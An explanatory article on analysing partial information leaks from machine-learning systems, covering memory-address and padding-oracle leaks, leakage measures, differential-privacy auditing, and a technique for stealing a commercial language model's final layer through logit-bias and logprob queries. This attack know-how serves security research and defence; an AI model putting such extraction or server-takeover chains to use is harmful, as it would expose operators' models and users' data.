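# Worst-case impact analysis of partial information leaks from machine-learning systems

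## What a partial leak is and why security analysts follow it up

A partial leak is an output or side effect of a computer system that reveals some, but not all, of a secret. In a machine-learning system, the secret might be the numbers inside a trained model, its training records, or a user's conversation with it. The leak might be one of those numbers, a yes-or-no answer about one record, or the length of an encrypted reply. Many such leaks are harmless, and analysts use worst-case impact analysis to find the harmful ones. They measure a small leak and work out what a realistic attacker could achieve by repeating it or combining it with another weakness. The practice comes from ordinary software security and from cryptography, where leaks of a single bit or number have compromised whole systems.

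### The parts of a machine-learning system and their secrets

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most of these are weights, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Training uses examples to set the values. When an operator puts the model into a product, ordinary software surrounds it, and each part of the system contains information that is meant to stay secret.

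| Part | What it does | What it may need to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the examples that shape the weights | Personal or confidential records, and whether a given record is there at all |
| Weights | Determine the model's outputs | The values themselves, and the model's size and layout |
| Filters | Block some inputs and outputs | Their rules and thresholds, and the material they remove |
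| Interface | Takes requests and returns answers or errors | The operator's hidden instructions, access keys, internal names and addresses |
| Network connection | Carries requests and replies, usually encrypted | What users ask and what they receive |
| Caches | Store recent work so that the server need not repeat it | Other users' recent requests |
| Tools | Let the model search, read files, send mail or run code | The documents and accounts within their reach |

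Leaking one of these secrets can help expose another. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) write in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that companies hide their weights because they are trade secrets and because an attacker who has them can more easily craft inputs that fool the model or extract sensitive training data. In a podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini describes someone who posts a document online by mistake and then deletes it. A model trained while it was online may still reproduce the document.

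Analysts who examine only the model miss many of a system's faults. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that the faults often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it behaved unpredictably, which exposed information about the system and helped an attacker search for better inputs.

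A small leak from ordinary serving software can help an attacker take over the server. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described flaws in Triton, a widely used program for running models. A very large request made Triton return an error message containing the full name of a private memory region. Triton also had a public feature that let customers name a memory region for their data, but it did not check that the region was theirs. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name and gain read and write access to the private region. Wiz saw several ways to use this access to take over the server, which could allow an attacker to steal models, intercept users' data and alter answers. Wiz withheld the technical details of the takeover, and NVIDIA released a fix the day Wiz published its findings.

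Security analysts call such a sequence an attack chain. Each step supplies something that the next step needs. How far a chain can go depends on the attacker, so an analyst begins by writing a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. Someone who can only send requests over the internet has different access from an employee with a login to the server, so a leak that is worthless to one may be decisive for the other.

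### A leaked memory address

Programs written in languages such as C often reserve a fixed amount of memory for incoming text. If a program copies in more text than fits, the excess overwrites the adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The return address, which records where the program should resume when the current function ends, is often stored nearby. An attacker who overwrites it can make the program run the attacker's code.

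Operating systems make this harder with address space layout randomisation (ASLR). They load a program's regions of memory at random positions, so the attacker does not know which address to write. Compilers add a canary, a secret random value in front of the return address, and the program stops if an overflow has changed it. Both defences rely on the attacker being unable to read the program's memory.

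Strackx, Younan and colleagues (2009), in *Breaking the memory secrecy assumption*, built a small server with two bugs to show how that assumption fails. The server copied a user's name into a space of 100 characters, using a function that leaves off the end marker when the name fills the space. When the server greeted the user, it printed past the end of the name and revealed the canary and two memory addresses. The leaked values did no damage by themselves, but the server also copied the password without checking its length. An attacker who knew the canary and an address could overflow the password's space, put the canary back unchanged and aim the return address correctly. Strackx and colleagues concede that their use of the password bug was a little artificial, but a logging program in the FreeBSD 3.2 operating system had contained a real over-read.

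Hauser, Menon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sleak* that the address of a single object often reveals the layout of a whole section of memory, because the operating system shifts each region as a block. Even part of an address helps an attacker. On the 64-bit Linux system they describe, the heap (memory for data that a program creates as it runs) had 28 random bits, or about 268 million possible positions. Earlier researchers had shown that guessing alone can defeat 16 random bits and estimated that it could also defeat 20, which is the number left after a leak of eight bits.

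NCC Group's *Research Insights* (2015) reported that people who write exploits largely regarded information leaks as the most important part of a successful attack. *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database in February 2026, describes such a leak in vLLM, a program that runs large language models. An invalid image made vLLM return an error message containing a heap address, which cut the number of memory positions an attacker would have to try from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then use a separate overflow in the JPEG2000 decoder to run commands on the server.

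### An error message about padding

The other classic case comes from encryption. Many ciphers work on blocks of fixed length, often eight or sixteen bytes, so the sender fills the last block with padding. In a common scheme, a message three bytes short gets three padding bytes, each with the value 3. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the padding has the right form, and removes it. If the form is wrong, many programs return an error.

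In 2002 Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, showed that this error is enough to decrypt the message. The attack concerns cipher block chaining (CBC), a way of encrypting in which each block depends on the one before. Let C be an encrypted block, B the encrypted block before it, and D the decryption step, which needs the key. The receiver recovers the text P as

P = D(C) ⊕ B

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker has intercepted B and C but has no key. The attacker replaces B with a chosen block R, sends R and C to the receiver, and watches whether the padding passes.

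The attacker varies the last byte of R until the receiver accepts, which takes 128 tries on average out of 256 possible values. Acceptance nearly always means that the last byte of D(C) ⊕ R is 1. That reveals the last byte of D(C), which the attacker combines with the genuine B to get the last byte of the text. For the next byte, the attacker adjusts R so that the last byte of D(C) ⊕ R is 2, then varies the second-to-last byte of R until that byte of the result is also 2. An eight-byte block takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 tries on average, whereas guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 2^64 possibilities, about 18 billion billion. The attacker can read the entire message this way without learning the key.

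Vaudenay's receiver is an oracle, a system that responds to an attacker's repeated queries about a secret, often revealing one bit each time. The error message is a side channel, a source of information other than the intended output. Hiding the error's wording may not close this channel. In *Practical Padding Oracle Attacks*, Rizzo and Duong (2010) attacked popular web development frameworks and found that the difference between a normal page and a failed one still revealed the bit when error messages were switched off. They also reversed the method to encrypt forged data without the key. They reported that, in the worst case, such forgeries could let an attacker run code on some sites' servers.

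The harm from a one-bit leak depends on how many queries the attacker can make. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a padding error ended the session, so Vaudenay's attacker got one guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of recovering a byte. WTLS, a variant for mobile phones, sent a warning but usually kept the session open, so the attacker could keep querying and carry out the full attack.

Vaudenay also examined a proposed encryption mode that had been proved secure against attackers who choose the messages to be encrypted. A version of the padding attack still worked on it and recovered part of the key. The proof was sound, but its threat model did not include padding errors.

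### A model as a keyed function

A cipher takes a message x and a secret key k and returns an encrypted text, E_k(x). A neural network similarly takes an input x and returns an output f_θ(x), where θ stands for all its parameters. Carlini and colleagues argue from this similarity that stealing a model is a code-breaking problem, in which the attacker chooses inputs, observes outputs and tries to work out the secret parameters.

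Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers whose outputs reveal nothing useful about the key, even to an attacker who chooses the inputs. Neural network designers aim for accuracy and have mostly not tried to resist such an attacker. On the podcast, Carlini says it would be "wildly surprising" if a trained model happened to leak as little as a cipher, and calls the argument proof by intuition. It is a good reason to expect some leakage, but it can't be used to estimate how much a model leaks or how hard the leaked information would be to collect.

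Carlini also distinguishes breaking a cipher from attacking a model. Cryptographers count a cipher as broken if an attacker can learn anything at all, for instance by telling its output from random noise slightly better than chance, even without knowing one bit of the key. That would not count as an attack on a model, whose outputs are not meant to look random. An attack on a model has to recover actual parameters, and Carlini's own goal is to recover the equivalent of the whole key. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) counts 64 bits of secret for each parameter, so a small network of 100,480 parameters holds about 6.4 million bits, compared with 128 for a common cipher key. A single answer that picks one label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits.

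Copying a model's behaviour is a different goal from recovering its weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that two networks can give identical answers with different weights, because reordering the internal units, or scaling one up and the next layer down to match, does not change the output. An analyst therefore has to specify what the secret is before calling a leak partial or total.

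Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of about that size in under an hour, but their threat model favored the attacker, who knew the network's layout, could send any input at 64-bit precision, and saw the complete numerical output. On the podcast, Carlini says that no one allows such precise inputs in practice. They also left out timing and every other side channel, so the comparison with a cipher covers only the model's outputs, not the system that produces them.

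### Average-case testing and worst-case analysis

Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on a fixed set of typical inputs, while a security analyst asks how it behaves on the input an attacker would pick. Vaudenay's receiver would pass any ordinary test, because every genuine message decrypts correctly and the error appears exactly when it should.

Carlini gives a blunter example in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A paper at a leading security conference presented a defence meant to stop attackers from fooling an image classifier with small changes to a picture. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. The paper's own attack raised that accuracy, although an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character of the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

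Carlini argues for thinking about adversaries because they give an estimate of the true worst case, since a failure that someone trying hard cannot cause will not happen by chance either. The anecdote also shows a weakness in this reasoning. The defence's designers had tried an attack, but it failed because it was a bad attack. A failed attack is reassuring only to the extent that the attacker was capable. Standard tests do not solve this problem. In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini writes that security has no single benchmark, since the attack that counts is the one built for the particular defence.

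The useful target for worst-case analysis is the worst realistic outcome, meaning the most harmful result that an attacker within the stated threat model could reach. A worst case with no limits is not much use. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the most heavily studied attacks on image models were not a significant concern for deployed products, because most real attackers could not alter inputs in the way the research assumed and had cruder methods that worked.

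### From a leak to an outcome

An analyst can get from a small leak to that judgement in five steps.

1. **Find the leak.** Any output that depends on a secret is a candidate, including errors, delays and silence. Some leaks do not look like leaks. Sleak, the tool that Hauser and colleagues built, traces which outputs of a program depend on a memory address, because a fragment of an address looks like any other random number to someone watching from outside.

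2. **Measure it.** The analyst works out how far the leak narrows the attacker's guesses. In the vLLM case the fall from 4 billion possibilities to 8 is worth about 29 bits.

3. **Repeat it.** Asking vLLM for the same address twice gains nothing, whereas each padding answer narrows the search further. The analyst needs to know whether new questions bring new information, how many the system allows, and what they cost. Evtimov and colleagues saw that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, and suggested cutting off anyone who sends several wrong inputs.

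4. **Join it to other weaknesses.** The analyst looks for a flaw that lacks exactly what the leak supplies, as the overflow in Strackx's server lacked an address. Flaws that leak nothing can join up as well. As a student, Carlini found a few common web flaws that would let an attacker change the enrolment of anyone who visited a certain page. With another flaw in the university's email program, one mass mailing could have withdrawn every student who opened it.

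5. **Judge the outcome.** The judgement names the worst result within the threat model and the conditions it needs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the vLLM chain 9.8 out of 10 and notes that a default installation asks for no password, but it also limits the danger to servers running a video model. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), includes a US government assessment from the day after publication that listed no known exploitation and a "total" technical impact. Judgements like these go out of date. In June 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reported that the repair had missed several other routes by which vLLM returned errors, and that the same address was still leaking through them. To turn that leak into control of a server, an attacker would again need a memory bug to go with it.

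## Measuring how much a leak gives an attacker

The vLLM error message leaked about 29 bits of a memory address. When all the possibilities are equally likely, each leaked bit doubles an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. Leaks of the same size can still carry very different risks, because attackers differ in what they already know, how many guesses they get and how much a partly right guess helps them. Analysts therefore use several measures, including some that model a particular attacker and others that limit how much any attacker could gain.

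### One guess at a PIN

Suppose a bank issues random four-digit PINs. A thief with one guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the thief learns the first digit, only 1,000 PINs remain and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. This tenfold rise corresponds to a leak of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

That figure is the min-entropy leakage, the number of bits by which an observation improves an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed it as a measure of leaks from programs. Let X be the secret and Y what the attacker observes. Smith calls the chance that the attacker's best guess is right the vulnerability, V. Before the leak, it is the probability of the likeliest secret:

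V(X) = max_x p(x)

After the leak, it is

V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the probability of observing y when the secret is x. The attacker makes the best guess for each possible observation, and the sum is the overall chance of being right. The leakage compares the two:

leakage = log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)]

If all secrets are equally likely and each secret always produces the same observation, this measure equals log₂ of the number of different observations. A first digit has ten possible values, so revealing it leaks log₂ 10 bits.

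The result depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose instead that customers choose their own PINs, that one in ten picks 1234, and that the rest spread evenly over the other numbers. A thief who guesses 1234 is right 10% of the time with no leak at all. Learning the first digit raises that to about 10.08%, a leakage of roughly 0.01 bits. The leakage is close to zero, yet a thief is far more likely to guess these customers' PINs than random ones. Leakage measures only how much the leak improves the thief's chance of guessing correctly, so an analyst also needs to know the chance before the leak.

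Min-entropy leakage also assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power. It counts an encrypted message as a total leak if the message completely determines the secret, even when nobody can do the calculation needed to recover it.

### Asking again

Now suppose the keypad checks each digit as the thief enters it and rejects a wrong one at once. The thief needs at most ten tries for each digit, or 40 in all, compared with up to 10,000 if the keypad checks only complete PINs. Vaudenay's padding attack works for the same reason, since the receiver lets the attacker confirm one byte at a time.

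Measuring the leak from a single answer does not show how much an attacker can learn from many. "Is the PIN 4071?" and "Is the first digit 4?" each have two possible answers, and each leaks one bit. Smith noticed the problem when comparing a password check, which tests whether a guess equals the secret, with a test of whether the secret is larger than the guess. After k password checks, the attacker can distinguish at most k + 1 groups of secrets, but k size comparisons can distinguish 2^k. For a random four-digit PIN, 14 password checks raise the chance of a correct guess to 15 in 10,000. Fourteen size comparisons are enough to find the PIN, because 2^14 is 16,384, which exceeds the 10,000 possible PINs.

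An analyst therefore has to measure the whole sequence of answers. A sequence of k yes-or-no answers has at most 2^k possible values, so it leaks at most k bits. If the digit-by-digit keypad locks after three tries and a thief then gets one guess at the PIN, that guess has at most an 8 in 10,000 chance of being right, however the thief chose the three tries.

### How an average hides a dangerous leak

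Before Smith's paper, researchers mostly measured leaks by mutual information, the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the secret. Smith built two small programs to show how this measure can mislead. Both programs take a random 64-bit secret. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The last-bits program always prints the secret's last nine bits.

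| | All-or-nothing program | Last-bits program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55 (about 36 million billion) |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The last-bits program is slightly worse by mutual information, but it leaves the secret practically unguessable, while the all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Mutual information understates this risk because it is an average, and revealing 64 bits an eighth of the time averages to eight bits.

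Min-entropy leakage ranks the two programs correctly, but it can give the same score to programs that pose different risks. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret also scores 61 bits. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer this program, since one of the eight must be right. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the attacker can see when it has printed the secret and guess only then. Smith conceded that a single number can't capture such differences.

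### Weighting guesses by their value

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, dealt with this by letting the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value to the attacker of making guess w when the secret is x. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain:

V_g(X) = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w, x)

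The g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio between the attacker's best expected gain after the leak and before it. If the gain function g is 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise, the result is min-entropy leakage. Other choices of g can reward a guess that is close or partly correct. To model an attacker who has three tries, the analyst lets each guess w be a set of three candidates. A negative gain can represent the penalty for setting off an alarm, but the ratio is then no longer meaningful and the analyst has to use the difference in gain instead.

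*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), a later paper by the same group, uses an example to show the limits of ratios. A server holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and leaks the password of one user picked at random. The leak raises an attacker's chance of guessing the entire database from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible, but it raises the chance of getting into any single account, no matter whose, from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so a measure based on ratios gives 10 bits in both cases.

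The difference between the two chances distinguishes these cases but not some others. A rise from 40% to 70% and a rise from one in a million to just over 30% are both increases of 30 percentage points, but the group considers the second far more significant. It seems safest to report the chances before and after the leak, so the reader can see both the ratio and the difference.

### A limit for every attacker

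An analyst often doesn't know what the attacker wants or already knows. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage to cover this case. It is the largest factor, expressed in bits, by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. That sounds impossible to calculate, since it ranges over every question an attacker might care about, but it has a short formula:

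maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

This measure depends only on which secrets are possible, not on how probable each one is. A leak of ℓ bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^ℓ. The first digit of a PIN, for example, leaks at most 3.3 bits, however customers choose their PINs. The 2014 paper by Alvim's group shows that the same quantity also caps g-leakage for every prior belief and every gain function with values from 0 to 1.

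Maximal leakage also limits what an attacker can gain about secrets that the leaking program never handles. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who uses the same password for Facebook and Twitter. A leak about the Facebook password is then also a leak about the Twitter account. Because the limit still applies to the Twitter account, the analyst doesn't need to list every account that might share a password.

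One practical weakness of maximal leakage is that it averages over observations, as Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*. Suppose a server prints a customer's whole four-digit PIN once in a million requests and otherwise reveals nothing. Its maximal leakage is only about 0.014 bits, but a bank handling a million requests a day would expose about one PIN a day. Grosse and colleagues use a pointwise version that measures the leakage from each possible output separately. An output that reveals the PIN then counts as 13.3 bits, the full information in the PIN.

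The other weakness is that estimating the leakage by experiment can take many samples. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest secret. If some input occurs once in a million, a test with a few thousand inputs will probably miss whatever that input leaks.

### Differential privacy as a cap on the total

Issa and colleagues show that the maximal leakages for independent secrets add up. Repeated answers about one secret are harder to control, because random errors protect the secret only if someone keeps count of the answers. Making a yes-or-no answer wrong at random a quarter of the time cuts its maximal leakage from 1 bit to 0.58. But if the errors are independent, an attacker can repeat the question and take the majority answer, which is wrong 16% of the time after three answers and 10% after five.

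Differential privacy provides a way of counting. It applies to a randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and releases something, such as a statistic or a trained model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs, M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. With δ at zero, the guarantee caps what an attacker can learn about whether someone's record is in the data. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, express the cap as a probability. An attacker who begins with suspicion p can end with at most

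p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

A suspicion of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and the release can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, they become at most 2.7 to 99, a suspicion of about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the factor is 2,981 and the suspicion can reach about 97%.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A 1% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
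| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

The cap survives repetition, at a price. Under the basic composition rule the epsilons and deltas of successive releases add, so eight releases at ε = 1 allow as much as one release at ε = 8. For many small releases there is a tighter rule, known as advanced composition. For k releases that each have the same ε and a δ of zero, it gives a total of

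kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

where δ is now a failure allowance for the whole series. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to 10 under the basic rule. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the tighter rule gives about 5.9. That is a big improvement, but 5.9 still permits the odds to rise more than 300-fold.

Readers of a privacy claim also need to know what counts as one record. Kazan and colleagues note that real deployments often protect either one user or one user's data for one day. If the unit is one day at ε = 1, someone who contributes for eight days is protected only at ε = 8.

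Kazan and colleagues show that δ is not the probability that the guarantee fails, although people often describe it that way. In their example, a manager receives a noisy count of how many employees feel unsupported, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 in 10 million. The manager starts out 50% sure that a particular employee answered no. They can prove that the manager's belief stays between 48% and 52% with at least 99% probability, which is a much weaker guarantee than the 1 in 10 million chance of failure that the common description implies.

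Differential privacy also leaves general facts unprotected. If a study establishes that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part. The guarantee limits only what the insurer learns because a particular person's record was in the study.

### Estimating epsilon by attack

The proof behind a privacy claim gives an upper limit on ε. An attack can give a lower limit. The usual attack is a membership test, which guesses whether a given record was in the data. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of present records that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of absent records that it wrongly flags. Differential privacy requires

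TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out, and rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

In the simplest form of the rule, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of TPR/FPR. A test that catches half of the present records and wrongly flags 1% of the absent ones shows that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the operator had claimed ε = 1, either the claim would be false or the software would have a bug.

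The simple form leaves out δ and treats the measured rates as exact. Leaving out δ matters most at very low false-positive rates, where δ can be as large as the rates themselves. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) replace the measured rates with cautious limits from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method. In one of their calculations the limits are 0.989 and 0.011, which give an ε of at least about 4.5. These are the limits, at 99% confidence, for an attack that is right in all 500 trials with the record and all 500 without it, so that many trials can never establish an ε above about 4.5, however bad the leak. Establishing an ε of 8 would take a flawless attack and nearly 16,000 trials of each kind.

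This takes a lot of computation when every trial means training a model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) states that high confidence often takes thousands or millions of observations. Auditors can save computation by testing many records in one training run, but *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) states that the usual conversions from error rates to ε require independent samples. Records that share a training run may influence one another.

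A low audit result, like any failed attack, is only weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might succeed. A high result is much stronger evidence of a problem. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats a lower limit on ε that exceeds the claimed value as evidence that the system violates its guarantee, and this finding would still hold if better attacks were found.

### Rare targets and false alarms

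The ratio of true to false positives also determines whether an attacker can trust a positive result. That depends on how common real targets are. If a fraction π of cases are real targets, the share of flagged cases that are real is

π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is a target, such as a record that was in the training data or an encrypted conversation on a particular subject. Among a million cases there are 100 targets, and a test that catches half of them finds 50. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the test also flags about 10 of the 999,900 other cases, so about 83% of the flagged cases are targets. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, it flags about 10,000 other cases, and about 0.5% of the flagged cases are targets.

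A test with a 1% false-positive rate is nearly useless for accusing anyone in a large population, even if 98% of its flags were correct when the developer tried it on equal numbers of targets and non-targets. So a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a membership test or traffic classifier, and researchers report how many targets an attack catches at very low false-positive rates.

Whether false alarms protect the target depends on what the attacker does next. The weak test still shrinks the search from a million cases to about 10,000 and raises the chance for each remaining case from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. That may be enough for an attacker who can check each candidate quickly, as a thief can check a PIN, but it would not be enough for one who has to send investigators to each address.

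When δ is zero, differential privacy limits TPR/FPR, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds, to at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7, so no test can raise a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 above about 2.7 in 10,000. At ε = 8, with the same prior, a positive result could be right up to 23% of the time.

### Attackers who know less

All these limits cover attackers stronger than most real ones. Kazan and colleagues' formula assumes that the attacker knows the target's details and every other record in the dataset, but not whether the target is included. An operator can fairly object that no such attacker exists and that the noise needed to stop one ruins the product. The loss of accuracy is certainly large. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 figures for CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset.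 The best private training reached about 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80%, while training without privacy exceeded 99%.

Some audits support the objection. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) tested Private Evolution, a method of producing synthetic text that resembles users' private text. A server sends out candidate texts, each user's device votes for the candidates nearest to that user's own writing, and the server sees only noisy totals. In the audit, the server followed the rules but planted 64 probes among 8,192 candidates, then tried to tell from the totals whether a known user was taking part. The proven limit was ε = 1.695, which allows the odds that the user was taking part to rise by a factor of up to 5.4. With real users' reviews and tweets, the strongest attack established ε values of 0.56 and 0.68, at most a doubling of the odds.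 When the known user's records were random strings, ε rose to about 1.1, which corresponds to a tripling of the odds.

So ordinary users in this system probably face less risk than the proof allows. But each attack used only five test users, and the result for random strings suggests that someone whose writing is unlike anyone else's may be more exposed than the typical user. A better attack could also raise all the figures.

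In *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) kept the assumption of an all-knowing attacker and simulated releases protected by Gaussian noise. The limits on the attacker's change of belief can fail when δ is above zero, but in the simulations they failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows. This excess caution comes from the mathematics of δ, not from the assumption about the attacker's knowledge.

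The objection that worst-case figures overstate leakage is weak for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise at every step. Modi and colleagues report that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proven ε under several threat models. Some of those audits used only the finished model, and one group came this close by planting a single image in the training data. For such records, the worst-case figure is close to the actual leakage.

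Modi and colleagues then added a filter that removes unusual records during training. The proven ε stayed the same, accuracy barely fell, and the audits gave lower figures, some close to zero. They conclude that either the filtered method is more private than anyone has proved, or existing attacks miss some of the leakage. An operator who advertised one of the near-zero figures would be assuming that the first explanation is correct.

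The guarantee in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only attackers who have at least b bits of uncertainty about the whole dataset, and it permits more accurate releases than classical differential privacy does. It is stricter than differential privacy in one respect, because it accounts for related records, such as those of relatives. However, it measures leakage by mutual information, an average whose weakness Smith's all-or-nothing program showed. A release could meet the limit and still, on rare occasions, reveal someone's entire record.

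Grosse and colleagues avoid that problem by scoring each output separately. They compare their method with local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before anyone collects it. Protecting against every possible distribution of the data amounts to local differential privacy, and its worst case is a population in which one value is almost certain. Their method instead estimates the real distribution from samples and protects against every distribution close to the estimate. This makes the released data more useful, but the guarantee fails only if the true distribution lies outside that range, a risk that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

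An operator can calculate that risk. The b in Wu and colleagues' model is much harder to justify because it depends on what the attacker already knows. It can also fall after the release, if an overlapping database leaks from another company, and by then the operator can't add more noise.

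## Leaks about the model's size and weights

Companies that sell access to a large language model usually keep its weights secret, and often its size too. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire final layer of two commercial OpenAI models for under $20 in total. They sent ordinary paid queries that exploited two minor options in OpenAI's interface. The final layer is a small part of a model, so the impact of this leak depends on what an attacker could do with that layer and whether anyone could recover the rest.

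### Why outputs reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Most of the model's layers serve to condense the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The final layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the l tokens, and it produces the logits z by multiplication:

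z = W g

The hidden dimension h, or width, is much smaller than the vocabulary size l. In the open model Llama 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000, so the 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows why this gives the width away.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit for prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, g = (5, 0) |
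|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the logits. The third column is twice the second minus the first, so it adds no new information, and neither would the column from any further prompt. Since only two columns are independent, the hidden vector must contain two numbers.

Attacking a real model requires thousands of columns, and rounding errors mean that no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the independent directions in data and measuring how strongly the data varies along each one. These strengths, called singular values, are 14.2, 3.5 and 0 for the toy columns. In a real model the last values are tiny but not zero, so the attacker looks for the largest proportional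 drop from one value to the next.

This method gave the width to within one on five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because eleven of the model's directions were too weak to detect at its normal numerical precision. Rounding Llama 7B's weights to 8 or even 4 bits did not hide its width.

### What the attacker learns about the final layer

The toy attacker can also see that C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and that D's is always twice A's minus B's. These relations narrow down W a great deal but don't determine it. The SVD gives the attacker W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. Carlini and colleagues proved that no one can recover W exactly from the logits, because the rest of the model can compensate for some changes to W, just as one layer can compensate for the scaling of another.

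In Llama 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G has about 17 million. By that count, the attacker gets 87% of the final layer, which makes up about 2% of the model.

### From five probabilities to every logit

No commercial interface known to Carlini and colleagues returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number to the logits of up to 300 tokens of their choice. Customers used this option, called logit bias, to block unwanted words or steer the output. Carlini says on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that logit bias was left over from when GPT-3 was a research tool, and that few people still used it.

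A large bias B can push any token into the top five, where its logprob becomes visible. The bias also shifts every other probability, but it shifts them all by the same factor, so the attacker can cancel the effect by comparing the token with a reference token R in the same answer:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where y is a logprob that the interface returns. If a bias of 10 gives a token a logprob of −1 while the reference token has −3, the token's true logit is 8 below the reference's. Each answer covers four tokens besides the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width can get by with a few more tokens than h.

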